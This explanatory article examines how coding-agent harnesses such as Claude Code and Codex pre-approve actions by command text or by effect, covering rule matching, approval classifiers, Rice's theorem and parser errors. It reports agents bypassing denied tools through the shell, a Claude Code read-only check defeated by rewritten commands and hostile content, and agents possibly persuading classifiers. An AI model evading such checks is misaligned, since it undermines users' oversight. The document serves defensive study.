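# Pre-approving AI Agents' Actions by Form or by Effect

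## Two ways to define a pre-approved class of actions

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling outside services or sending messages. This is the working definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, which adds that the field has not agreed on a definition. The language model in an agent only takes in and produces text, so a separate program, called the harness, turns its replies into actions. According to Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions it specifies, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the work is done. Usage varies, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) warns, and some writers use "harness" only for this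 loop. The broader use, which covers everything around the model, suits questions of permission because it includes the permission settings.

A tool call is a model's request to run one of its tools. In a coding agent, the tool is often a shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system, and the call contains a command such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. Joshi leaves it to the harness to run the command, refuse it, or ask a person.

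A plan is an aim and the series of calls meant to achieve it, for example "clear out the old build, compile again, run the tests, publish if they pass". Agents seldom follow a complete list of commands fixed at the start. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes them as working over many turns and adapting to intermediate results, so the tenth command may depend on what the ninth returned. Full plan review means judging the whole plan against its purpose, alternatives and risks before any of it runs, roughly as a senior engineer reviews a colleague's proposed change to a live database.

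### Why people approve whole classes in advance

When an AI agent asks a person before every action, people stop reading the requests, which weakens this obvious safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in permission prompts, and reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, where people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

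By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of this difference is to be expected, since most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, as Anthropic concedes, and a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. But a plan comes with a purpose that the reviewer can check it against, and a lone command usually does not.

People approve agents' actions in bulk. An approved class is a set of actions or plans that an agent may carry out without fresh review, and a template is the written definition of such a class. A common template is the allow rule, a harness setting that lets matching actions run without a prompt. A user can create one with a single keystroke. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code documentation shows the prompt for `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests, with "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm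 test *" among the answers. The asterisk stands for any further text, so this answer approves a family of commands. The saved rule also applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's folder and its recorded history).

A person or system then has to decide whether each new action belongs to the family. This membership check differs from a sandbox, which is an environment enforced by the operating system that limits what a running command can touch. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish sandboxes, which determine what an agent can touch, from approval settings, which determine when it must ask.

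### The same command in two projects

`make` is a utility that builds software by following recipes in a file named the Makefile, which each project supplies. The command `make clean` runs whatever recipe the Makefile lists under the name "clean". By custom, that recipe deletes files that earlier builds generated and that the next build will regenerate, but nothing enforces this.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) open *Shall We Approve?* with an example of one command that has different effects in two projects, and then run an experiment with similar commands. A user asks an agent to remove the build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs the project's `clean` recipe and, if that succeeds, builds the project. In one project the recipe deletes the folder `build/`. In the other it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's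 history and is the usual local means of recovering the source. The request and the command are identical in both cases, and only the Makefiles differ.

A surface criterion defines the approved class by the text of an action, meaning its command, parameters and target. For example, "any command that begins with `make clean`" includes both projects' commands. An effects criterion defines the class by what an action changes or causes. "Any command that deletes nothing outside `build/`" includes the harmless command and excludes the harmful one. Writers also call these criteria syntactic and semantic, respectively.

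Ordinary commands can raise the same problem. `npm test` runs whatever script the project has registered under that name, so the saved rule covers a script that anyone with write access to the project can later change. Projects can also attach scripts, known as hooks, to `git` operations. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code prompts the user for approval when a command moves into a different folder and then runs `git` there, because doing so can execute that folder's hooks.

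Commands with different text can also have the same effect. For example, `rm -r src`, a short Python script and `make clean` run in the wrong project can all delete the same source code. *SecureGARD* (2026), a proposal for governing agents that use many tools, addresses this problem. Tools have different names and argument formats for equivalent operations, so a rule written for one tool's interface transfers badly to another environment. *SecureGARD* therefore translates each call into a description of the kind of action, its effects, the roles of its parameters and the surrounding context, and states the rules in terms of that description.

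An effects criterion can be fixed or can depend on the user's request. A machine can check a fixed criterion, such as "deletes nothing outside `build/`", once it has a list of changes. But Wu and colleagues point out that one task may ask for the deletion of files whose deletion would be a disaster in another, so they test whether a command's effects fall within the scope of the user's request. This requires judging what the user wanted, which is already part of full plan review.

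### What the criterion is about, and what the checker is given

A checker with an effects criterion often does not know an action's effects. The criterion determines whether the checker judges an action's form or its effect, and the evidence is whatever information the checker has to make that judgment. The two can be chosen separately, and treating them as one choice causes much confusion.

Claude Code's auto mode illustrates the gap. A second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic instructs it to weigh an action's "real-world impact" and look past the surface text of the command, so its criterion is the action's effect. But the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds tool output because it can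 contain hostile instructions. If the agent wrote the Makefile during the session, the classifier can see the recipe for `make clean` in the tool calls. If the Makefile came with the project, the classifier has little more than the word "clean" to go on, even if the agent has just read the file.

Criterion and evidence combine into three main cases.

| Membership check | Criterion | Evidence | Result for `make clean` |
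|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Form | The command's text | The same verdict in both projects |
| Effect guessed from text | Effect | The command's text, perhaps with the conversation or the files it refers to | The same verdict, unless the checker also reads the Makefile |
| Effect observed | Effect | A record of what the command did in a trial run | The verdicts can differ, because the deletion of `src/` is on record |

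*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prints the instructions for one harness's shell tool, which define the pre-approved class by a plain text pattern. Read-only commands on a short list, including `ls` and `git status`, run without a prompt. The harness refuses `sudo` and `rm -rf` outright and sends everything else to a person for approval. It does not track which files a shell command has touched, so it has no record of effects even after the command has run.

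Checkers vary in how much effort they put into guessing a command's effect. *CARE* (2026), a checker for shell commands, judges one command in isolation before it runs and answers allow, warn or deny. It analyses the command's meaning and the paths it names as well as its spelling, but it looks at nothing beyond the command. A more thorough checker could open the Makefile and work out what the recipe will do, though it would still be predicting the effect by reading. A checker confined to the command itself gets identical input in the two projects and must treat them identically, which can be proved formally in a few steps.

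Observing a command's effects requires running it. Wu and colleagues run it in a container, an isolated copy of the working environment, and record what it does. A separate model then judges the record, and the harness keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The record covers only one run, and a command that depends on the time or on chance may behave differently on the next.

Some checkers fall between these cases. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun giving the auto mode classifier selected facts about the project, such as whether there is uncommitted work that a `git` command is about to throw away. These facts describe the project's state but not the command's effects. A tool's author can also declare its effects in advance. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tools labelled this way and argues that the same policy about effects can then apply to both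 a calendar and a shop. The checker has to trust the labels, and they suit tools with one fixed job but aren't useful for a shell, which can run anything.

### Two ways of being wrong

A membership check can accept an action that someone should have reviewed (a false accept) or send a harmless action to review (a false reject). Anthropic calls these errors false negatives and false positives, respectively, because its classifier detects dangerous actions, so a "positive" is an alarm.

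If the template admits `make clean`, the project whose recipe deletes the source code gets a false accept. Without the rule, the project with the harmless recipe gets a false reject at every build. No rule based on the command's text can avoid both errors, however it is worded.

The false-accept rate is a share of the dangerous actions and the false-reject rate is a share of the harmless ones, so the two are easy to misread side by side. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 10 deserve review, and the checker has a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 1%. It lets 2 dangerous commands through and sends about 18 to review, more than half of them harmless. People who face many needless prompts stop reading them, so false rejects also reduce safety somewhat when the reviewer is human.

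Whether an acceptance was false also depends on how far ahead one looks. Immediate effects are the changes a machine can record as the action runs, such as files written, connections opened or database rows deleted. Downstream consequences follow later or elsewhere, for example when a service breaks or a secret reaches someone who should not have it. The two can differ greatly in size. Suppose a live website serves its pages from the well-behaved project's `build/` folder. Then `make clean` takes the website down, even though it deletes nothing outside `build/` and so meets the effects criterion.

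Sending code to a shared repository (`git push`) has the same structure. The immediate effects are a connection and a transfer of data. Anthropic observes that an identical push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes, and had the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Later effects matter too. Wu and colleagues tell their approving model to consider behaviour that a command sets up for a later install, build, commit or startup, because one line added to a startup file is a tiny change when it is made but can have larger effects later.

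### Two claims about cost and error

The choice between form and effect depends largely on two claims. One is that checks on form, which compare strings, take little computing time and their rules take little human effort to write and keep current, but they admit consequential actions. An action is consequential if a careful reviewer would have stopped it or at least wanted to look at it first. Evidence for the claim would be false accepts of such actions, in tests and in real use, under rules that people actually write. The claim would be much weaker if these false accepts were rare or if somewhat better rules prevented them.

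The other claim is that checking effects can take nearly as much work as reviewing the whole plan. Supporting it requires an estimate of both. Checking effects involves a trial run, an isolated environment to run it in, and a judgment about whether the recorded changes were wanted. Reviewing the plan takes the time a competent reviewer, human or machine, would spend on its purpose, alternatives and risks. The comparison may vary with the criterion, since it is much easier to establish which files were deleted than what happened to a website.

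## How rules on commands, parameters and targets are matched

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both let users approve classes of commands by their text. Their rule languages look alike but match commands differently, so the same command can be pre-approved in one and need approval in the other.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that Codex and Claude Code now apply fixed rules first, then a language model that classifies the action, and finally a prompt to the user or limits enforced by the operating system. The study's April edition had found no such classifier in Codex. When the rules don't decide an action, it therefore goes to a model or a person, depending on the user's settings.

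### Codex compares lists of arguments

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual configuration lets Codex read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, but Codex must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. An allow rule makes an exception to these limits by letting a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI says this is often better than loosening the sandbox for everything.

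OpenAI's *Rules* describes the language, which the company still labels experimental. A user writes each rule as a call to a function named `prefix_rule`. This one covers `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, and lets the agent look at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Looking at pull requests changes nothing",
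    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
    not_match = ["gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888"],
)
```

The `pattern` gives the words a command must start with, and the inner brackets list alternatives for one position. The `decision` can be `allow`, `prompt` (ask each time) or `forbidden`, and defaults to `allow`. The last three fields hold an explanation for human readers and examples for testing.

Codex first turns a command into a list of arguments, the form in which the operating system receives it. For example, `gh pr view 7888` becomes `gh`, `pr`, `view`, `7888`. Codex then compares this list with the pattern one position at a time. The first three arguments fit the pattern's three positions, and anything may follow, so the rule matches.

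`gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` displays the same pull request but also names its project. The rule doesn't match this command because the third argument is `--repo`, and the pattern requires `view` or `list` there. If the agent puts the option at the end, the command matches. OpenAI's documentation uses these two commands to show that a pattern must be an exact prefix.

When several rules match one command, Codex applies the strictest decision. `forbidden` is stricter than `prompt`, and `prompt` is stricter than `allow`. If a user allows every command that starts with `git` but forbids `git push`, Codex blocks `git push origin main` because it matches both rules.

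A shell line often contains several commands. For example, `git add . && rm -rf /` marks the current folder's changes for the next commit and then tries to delete everything on the machine. An agent usually passes the whole line to the shell as a single string, so the argument list is `bash`, `-lc` and that string. Comparing this list with the rules would not detect `git` or `rm`.

Codex therefore splits the line if it consists only of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It checks each part separately and applies the strictest result to the whole line. A rule that allows `git add` covers the first part here but not the second, so Codex does not approve the line automatically.

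If a script uses more advanced features, such as variables, wildcards, loops or redirection (sending a command's output to a file), Codex treats the whole script as one command beginning with `bash` instead of splitting it. An allow rule for `git add` cannot match that command, so the user loses some convenience but nothing unexpected is allowed. A `forbidden` rule for `rm` cannot match it either, so protection comes from the sandbox and the approval prompt.

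### Claude Code compares text with wildcards

A Claude Code rule names a tool and, in parentheses, the uses of that tool it covers. The Bash tool runs shell commands, so `Bash(npm run build)` covers only the exact command `npm run build`. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that starts with `git log`.

Small differences in a rule's spelling change which commands it matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program that lists open files, because the space before the asterisk is part of the pattern. `Bash(ls*)` matches both. The position of the asterisk also matters. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `Bash(git * main)` in its sample settings, which matches both `git merge main` and `git push origin main`. Claude Code now warns the user at startup about allow rules with an asterisk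 in that position, because the word it replaces determines what `git` does.

Besides allow rules, Claude Code has ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. The sample settings also denied `git push *`, so Claude Code would have blocked `git push origin main` even though an allow rule matched it.

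A more specific rule gets no priority over a broader one. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the example of a user who denies `aws *`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. The deny rule still blocks the listing. To let only the listing run without approval, the user has to remove the deny rule and let the other `aws` commands prompt for approval.

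Claude Code also has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only and runs without a prompt, such as `ls`, `cat` and some forms of `git`. Let *A* be the commands that match an allow rule, *R* the read-only commands, *K* those that match an ask rule and *D* those that match a deny rule. The approved class is then

$$(A \cup R) \setminus (K \cup D).$$

A new deny or ask rule for shell commands can therefore only shrink the class, and a new allow rule can only enlarge it. The order of the rules in the file doesn't matter. Codex's strictest-decision rule has the same property, so both systems are easier to reason about than one in which later rules override earlier ones.

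Claude Code also splits compound commands. A line runs without a prompt only if every part belongs to the approved class, and any part that matches a deny or ask rule blocks the line or triggers a prompt. Claude Code checks for parts that match these rules even inside loops and nested commands, where Codex would leave the script whole. When it can't fully parse a command, it does not treat the command as read-only, and it always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

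Before matching, Claude Code removes certain wrappers, which are programs that run another command. A rule for `npm test *` therefore matches `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the tests with a 30-second limit. Claude Code does not remove others, including `devbox run`, which runs a command inside a prepared development environment. A rule for `devbox run *` would therefore match any command that follows, so Anthropic advises users to include the inner command in the rule, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

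### Rules on targets and parameters

Rules can also restrict which files the agent may touch. `Edit(src/**)` covers edits to anything in the folder `src`, and the double asterisk extends the rule to subfolders. The start of the path determines where the pattern applies:

| Start of pattern | Where Claude Code looks |
|---|---|
| `//` | From the root of the file system |
| `~/` | From the user's home folder |
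| `/` | From a folder tied to the settings file that contains the rule |
| No prefix, or `./` | From the current folder |

In a Claude Code rule, a path that starts with a single slash, such as `/Users/alice/file`, is not a complete path, though it is on most systems. A user who writes a deny rule that way may protect a file that doesn't exist instead of the intended one.

Claude Code interprets allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly. As an allow rule, `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder. As a deny rule, it covers folders named `src` at any depth below. For a symbolic link, which is a file entry that points to another location, an allow rule applies only if both the link and its destination match, while a deny rule applies if either does. For example, if a user allows reading the project folder but denies reading `~/.ssh`, where private keys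 are kept, Claude Code blocks reading a key through a link inside the project. It has to look up the link on disk to do this, so its decision depends on slightly more than the text of the request.

Parameters are harder to match. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "are fragile". Its example is `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which is meant to let the program `curl` fetch web addresses only on GitHub. The rule fails to match if the agent puts an option before the address, writes `https` for `http`, stores the address in a variable, or follows a short link that leads to GitHub.

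In an allow rule, each of these mismatches is a false reject, and the user gets a needless prompt. In a deny rule, the same mismatch could be dangerous, because the request would get past the rule and its outcome would depend on other settings.

Anthropic recommends blocking `curl` and similar programs and giving the agent a dedicated tool for fetching pages, with a rule such as `WebFetch(domain:github.com)`. The rule still matches the action's form, but the tool receives the address as a separate field, so Claude Code can extract the host name and compare it with the rule without guessing which part of a long command is the address.

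Deny and ask rules can match many individual parameters of built-in tools, for example to block the agent from starting a helper agent on a particular model. Anthropic does not extend this to allow rules, because one acceptable parameter value does not show that the rest of the call is acceptable.

### Six commands under both systems

Suppose a user allows viewing pull requests, `git add` and `npm test` in both Codex and Claude Code. In Codex the patterns are `["gh", "pr", "view"]`, `["git", "add"]` and `["npm", "test"]`. In Claude Code they are `Bash(gh pr view *)`, `Bash(git add *)` and `Bash(npm test *)`, and a person answers the prompts. The outcomes below follow from the two companies' documentation.

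| Command | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | Match | Match |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | No match: the third argument is `--repo` | No match: the text does not start with `gh pr view` |
| `git add . && rm -rf /` | No automatic approval: only the first part matches | Prompt: only the first part matches |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | No match: the first argument is `timeout` | Match, after removal of `timeout 30` |
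| `npm test > results.txt` | No match: one unsplit script that begins with `bash` | `npm test` matches, and Claude Code checks `results.txt` against the file rules |
| `npm test` | Match | Match |

The two `gh` commands do the same thing, so both products falsely reject the one with the option first. A user could add a rule for the second form, but `gh` accepts many options and each may need its own rule. Claude Code avoids false rejects for `timeout` and for the saved output because Anthropic has written code for those cases.

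Both products stop `git add . && rm -rf /` even without a rule about `rm`, because no rule allows `rm`. An allow list therefore gives some protection against commands its author never thought of.

A rule can match `npm test` exactly, but the project still decides which script the command runs. In the example in npm's documentation, the script is `node test.js`, which runs one file. Even `Bash(npm test)`, which has no asterisk and so accepts only that exact command, allows whatever script the project defines. By contrast, the developers of `gh` decide what `gh pr view` does, so someone writing a rule can look it up once and rely on the answer in every project, at least until `gh` changes.

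In Codex, the allow rule for `npm test` also removes the sandbox's limits on the project's test script. Without the rule, Codex can already run the tests in the sandbox, where the script has no network access and cannot write outside the project. A user whose tests work inside the sandbox is better off without the rule.

### The rules that ship with six products

Most users start with default rules. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) counted the default rules for shell commands in six harnesses and measured the code behind them where they could.

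| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code | Patterns users can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Not public | Wildcards |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 | Prefixes |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 | Wildcards |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 | Regular expressions |
| Cursor | None | None | Wildcards, for allow rules only |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 | Regular expressions, with no ask rules |

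Regular expressions are patterns that can describe repetition and alternatives, so they allow finer distinctions than wildcards but are harder to read. A larger rule set isn't necessarily safer. Cursor ships with no default rules and Codex with 120, but both run commands in a sandbox by default.

Codex has about 39 lines of code per rule, Copilot about 46 and Gemini CLI 20, which is surprisingly many for a task as simple as comparing strings. A bare pattern fits on one line, so most of this code probably does other work, such as splitting commands and recognising dangerous options.

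Claude Code's read-only list includes `find`, which searches for files but can also delete what it finds, so Claude Code prompts when the command contains `-delete`. It also prompts for an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could expand it into a file name that `find` would read as `-delete`. The program `ps` lists running programs, and one of its options also prints their environment variables, which often contain passwords. Claude Code checks for that option, but Anthropic added part of the check only in a recent version.

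Each exception records someone's discovery about what a program can do. Checks on form take little compute to run and, for a user who accepts the defaults, little effort to set up. The vendor, however, has to keep learning about programs and their options, though it does this work once for all its users.

### Why rules on form are attractive

With the same rules and the same command, a text rule gives the same answer every time, except in cases such as symbolic links, where the answer also depends on the disk. OpenAI wrote its rule format in Starlark, a language similar to Python, partly because Codex can evaluate a rule without changing anything on the machine. A language model that reviews actions may judge the same command differently on another day or after an update, and a cleverly worded file may mislead it, which can't happen with a text rule. Anthropic points out that instructions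 in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, while Claude Code enforces the rules whatever the model has read.

Matching is also fast, because the harness compares short strings with a few hundred patterns at most, on the user's own machine. OpenAI notes that its automatic reviewer makes extra model calls, which add to a customer's usage.

People can also read the rules. OpenAI (2026) published two that its own engineers use, each with a one-line reason. One allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`. The other allows only the subcommands `get`, `describe` and `logs` of `kubectl`, a program for managing groups of servers. A colleague who knows these programs can check in under a minute that both rules permit only inspection. The engineer who wrote them judged the effects in advance, and Codex reuses that judgment each time a command's text matches.

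Readable rules make it possible to hold someone responsible for approving a class of actions. Teams can keep Claude Code's settings in version control, which records who added each allow rule and when. Administrators can impose rules that individual users can't override. If a downloaded project includes allow rules, Claude Code lists them and applies them only after the user accepts the folder as trusted. The project's deny rules apply without this consent because they only restrict what the agent can do. Codex can log whether a person or the configuration approved each action, so a security team can see how much its rules are letting through.

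These benefits depend on someone reading the rules. Codex sometimes suggests a new prefix rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI tells users to check the suggestion carefully before accepting it. Claude Code offers to remember an approval only if the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* has students go through their rules line by line and reject any they couldn't defend. It also advises adding allow rules one at a time, when a prompt becomes annoying and the student can explain why skipping it is safe.

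Finally, users can test a rule without running the command. Codex rules have `match` and `not_match` fields for examples that should and should not fit the pattern, and Codex checks these when it loads the file, before the rule takes effect. A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, reports which rules match a given command and the strictest decision among them. Users can find the problem with `--repo` in a few seconds with it.

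These tests cover the matching alone: `npm test` fits the pattern `["npm", "test"]` whatever the project's script does.

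## What the text of a command cannot settle

The script behind `npm test` varies between projects, so any rule for that command will be wrong in some of them. A short proof extends this to every check that reads only the command's text, however sophisticated. By Rice's theorem (1953), reading more than the text is not always enough either.

### One text, different effects

Let $t$ be the text of a command and $s$ the state of the machine when the command runs, meaning its files, installed programs, settings and anything else that can influence the outcome. Let $E(t, s)$ be the command's effect in that state and $C$ the set of acceptable effects. The user's request is fixed, so $C$ is too. A text check is a function $M(t)$ that returns either "accept" or "review".

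Suppose that one command is harmless in state $s_1$ and harmful in state $s_2$:

$$E(t, s_1) \in C \quad \text{and} \quad E(t, s_2) \notin C.$$

Then $M$ gives a wrong answer in one of the two states. It receives only $t$, so it returns the same verdict in both. "Accept" is a false accept in $s_2$, and "review" is a false reject in $s_1$. These are the only two verdicts, which completes the proof. The two projects described earlier are such a pair of states for the command `make clean`.

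The proof assumes nothing about how $M$ works, so it covers both a wildcard pattern and a large language model that receives only the command. A better model can't help, because the missing fact is not in its input. Randomness doesn't help either. If $M$ accepts $t$ with probability $p$, it falsely accepts in $s_2$ with probability $p$ and falsely rejects in $s_1$ with probability $1-p$, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

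How much this matters depends on how often the harmful state occurs. If a command is harmful in a share $q$ of runs, always accepting it is wrong in a share $q$ of them and always reviewing it is wrong in a share $1-q$. No check based only on the text can have an error rate on that command below the smaller of the two. For many everyday commands $q$ is tiny, which is why allow rules are tolerable.

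The two errors also waste different amounts of time. If a false accept wastes time $L$ and a needless review wastes time $r$, accepting wastes less time on average when $qL < (1-q)r$, where $q$ is the probability that a run is harmful. For example, if a needless prompt takes ten seconds and a deleted source folder takes eight hours to rebuild, pre-approval saves time only if fewer than about one run in 2,900 is harmful.

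This calculation treats $q$ as a fixed frequency. If someone changes the test script on purpose, past experience says little about the next run.

Some actions depend on the state much less than shell commands do. A file edit specifies its changes in the call itself, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a reviewer can read the new text before it is written to disk. But if the edit plants harmful code, the harm comes when a later command runs the file, and the text of that command may be ordinary.

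### One effect, many texts

The reverse problem is that different texts can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter meant to prevent deletion would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands and functions. They studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52, a contributing factor was that a filter didn't recognize a command's effects. In 77, the agent could use the shell to get around a restriction on a built-in tool, for example by reading a file with `cat` after the harness had denied a read. An agent can do this without malice, since it will often try another way when one fails.

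No list of exact texts can cover every way of producing an effect, because there are infinitely many. Anyone can take a script and keep adding lines that do nothing, and each version will be a new text with the same effect.

A pattern can match infinitely many texts, so a broad enough one could catch every deletion. But it would have to match every command that can run arbitrary code, including `python3`, `make` and `npm`, and would block most of the work a coding agent is meant to do. A list of forbidden texts therefore either misses some deletions or blocks a lot of harmless work.

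A list of allowed texts makes the opposite error. It sends harmless commands to review when they are equivalent to allowed ones but written differently, as with the `gh` command whose option came in an unexpected place.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A checker might escape both problems by reading the program that a command runs and working out what it will do. Rice (1953) proved a limit on this approach in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The proof concerns programs that output non-negative integers, perhaps forever, so that each program generates a set of numbers. For any property that some of these sets have and others lack, such as containing the number 7, no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly, in finite time, whether its set has the property.

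The theorem has three conditions:

- The property must concern what the program computes. Whether a script contains the letters `rm` is a question about its text, and a computer can answer it easily.
- The property must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some lack it.
- The procedure must work for every program. Rice notes that special methods for particular functions will of course exist.

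The same reasoning applies to files. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every script, whether running it would delete `src/`. Take any program $p$ and write a script with two steps:

1. Simulate $p$, so that nothing it does touches real files.
2. Delete `src/`.

This script deletes the folder if and only if $p$ eventually stops, so the procedure would reveal whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that, so the procedure cannot exist. *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides from Wellesley College, lists the general version of this question, whether evaluating an expression has a side effect, among those that no program can always answer.

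The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a program could, given enough time, trace every state they might pass through. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, which is far too many to trace in practice.

Programs can still be analyzed usefully despite Rice's theorem, which is often cited as though it made such analysis hopeless. According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis can be any two of automatic, certain to finish and exact, but not all three. Giving up exactness is the usual course, and Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) say in their textbook *Static Program Analysis* that reasoning about programs without running them must generally involve approximation. A cautious checker can answer "this script might delete files" whenever it can't rule deletion out. It will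 flag some harmless scripts, but it will miss no harmful ones if its reasoning covers everything the script can do.

Another option is to restrict the language. If an agent can submit only a list of operations such as "copy this file to that folder", with no loops and no calls to other programs, a checker can read the intended changes off the list. But the restriction has to be severe. Banning endless loops is not enough to make the general question decidable, because Rice extended the theorem to the primitive recursive functions, whose computations always finish.

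The theorem also does not rule out testing a command by running it once from a known state. To learn whether a command deletes `src/` within the next ten minutes, starting from the files as they are now, a checker can run it on a copy of the files and see. This test covers a single run with a time limit, whereas Rice's theorem concerns everything a program could ever produce, so the result applies only to that run. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a hostile program could detect that it is in a test environment or delay its harm until later.

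The state-dependence proof and Rice's theorem describe different obstacles. In the proof, the checker lacks information that no amount of computing can supply. Under Rice's theorem, even a checker that has the entire program cannot always work out the answer. Giving a checker more to read can supply the missing information but cannot remove the limit on computation.

### Sound checks and complete checks

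Program analysts distinguish two kinds of imperfect check, sound and complete. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering professor, writes in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that a sound analysis rejects all violations and a complete analysis accepts everything desirable. A sound approval check therefore has no false accepts, and a complete one has no false rejects.

Meyer stresses that whether an error makes an analysis unsound or incomplete depends on what counts as a violation. If an analyser wrongly reports that some code can never run, a programmer looking for style advice gets a harmless false alarm, and the analysis is incomplete. If a compiler uses the same report to remove unused code, it deletes code the program needs, and the analysis is unsound.

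Either property is easy to get by itself. A check that sends everything to review is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. For text checks, the best achievable versions of both have exact descriptions:

$$\text{Always} = \{t : E(t,s) \in C \text{ for every } s\}$$

$$\text{Sometimes} = \{t : E(t,s) \in C \text{ for at least one } s\}$$

A check that reads only a command's text is sound only if every command it accepts is acceptable in every state, and complete only if it accepts every command that is acceptable in at least one state. It can be both only if no command's acceptability depends on the state.

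The table applies this to five commands. An effect is acceptable here if it does not delete or alter any file outside `build/`. Every project considered has a `src` folder, and `ls`, `rm` and `cp` are the standard programs.

| Command | Acceptable when | Best sound text check | Best complete text check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls src` | Always | Accept | Accept |
| `rm -r src` | Never | Review | Review |
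| `cp notes.txt build/notes.txt` | `build/notes.txt` is not a link to a file elsewhere | Review: false reject in ordinary projects | Accept: false accept if the link exists |
| `npm test` | The project's test script leaves other files alone | Review: false reject in most projects | Accept: false accept in some |
| `python3 setup.py` | The same is true of `setup.py` | Review: false reject in most projects | Accept: false accept in some |

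The command in the `cp` row names a fixed program, a source and a destination inside `build/`, but its text doesn't settle which file it will write to. If the destination already exists as a symbolic link, `cp` writes to the file the link points to, so even this command is outside Always.

The sound column accepts only `ls src`, and a user with such a template would get a prompt for nearly every useful command. Meyer argues that missed violations generally do more damage than false alarms, which favours soundness, but also that people abandon an analyser that gives them too many irrelevant warnings. Real allow lists fall between the columns. They accept `npm test` because it is usually harmless, and reject harmless commands that nobody listed.

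### When the checker and the shell read a command differently

The argument so far assumes that the checker has parsed the command correctly, dividing the text into programs, options and file names. But the shell does its own parsing when it runs the line. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards into the names of existing files and substitutes the output of one command into another. The checker has to reproduce this with separate code, and wherever its result differs from the shell's, the shell runs a different command from the one the checker approved.

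The checker cannot fully solve this by copying the shell's grammar, because part of the parsing depends on the state of the machine. The shell expands `rm *.log` to different files depending on what is in the folder, and a variable's value may come from a settings file that the checker never opens.

Parsing errors occur even when nobody is trying to cause them. Wu and colleagues found many in SABER, a benchmark that measures how often coding agents do damage. Its scoring program inferred some effects from the text of the agents' commands, and made these mistakes among others:

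- It split lines at every `|`, even inside quotation marks, so a search for the text `scp` could count as running `scp`, a program that copies files to other machines.
- It ignored `;` and `&&`, so in a line that deleted one file and then listed another, it recorded the listed file as deleted.
- When an agent wrote a script to a file, it treated the script's lines as commands the agent had run.

After the researchers corrected these and other false alarms, the measured rate of harm for an agent working without any approval step fell from 22.9% to 19.7%. The same sort of parser can also miss harm. The original scoring program looked only at the last file name after `rm`, so if a command deleted several files, it would have overlooked all but the last.

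In an approval check, that second kind of mistake is a security hole. The *CARE* paper cites a published vulnerability in Claude Code that let an attacker get past its check for read-only commands by rewriting a command so that the check misread its structure. A reliable attack also needed hostile content in what the model was reading.

Checkers usually don't approve commands they can't parse, which makes them sounder but less complete. Claude Code and Codex both withhold automatic approval from some of these commands, and *CARE* denies a command if parsing fails and the text contains signs of high risk. *CARE* also undoes common disguises before it analyses a command, but describes this as bounded normalisation that does not recover the command's full meaning.

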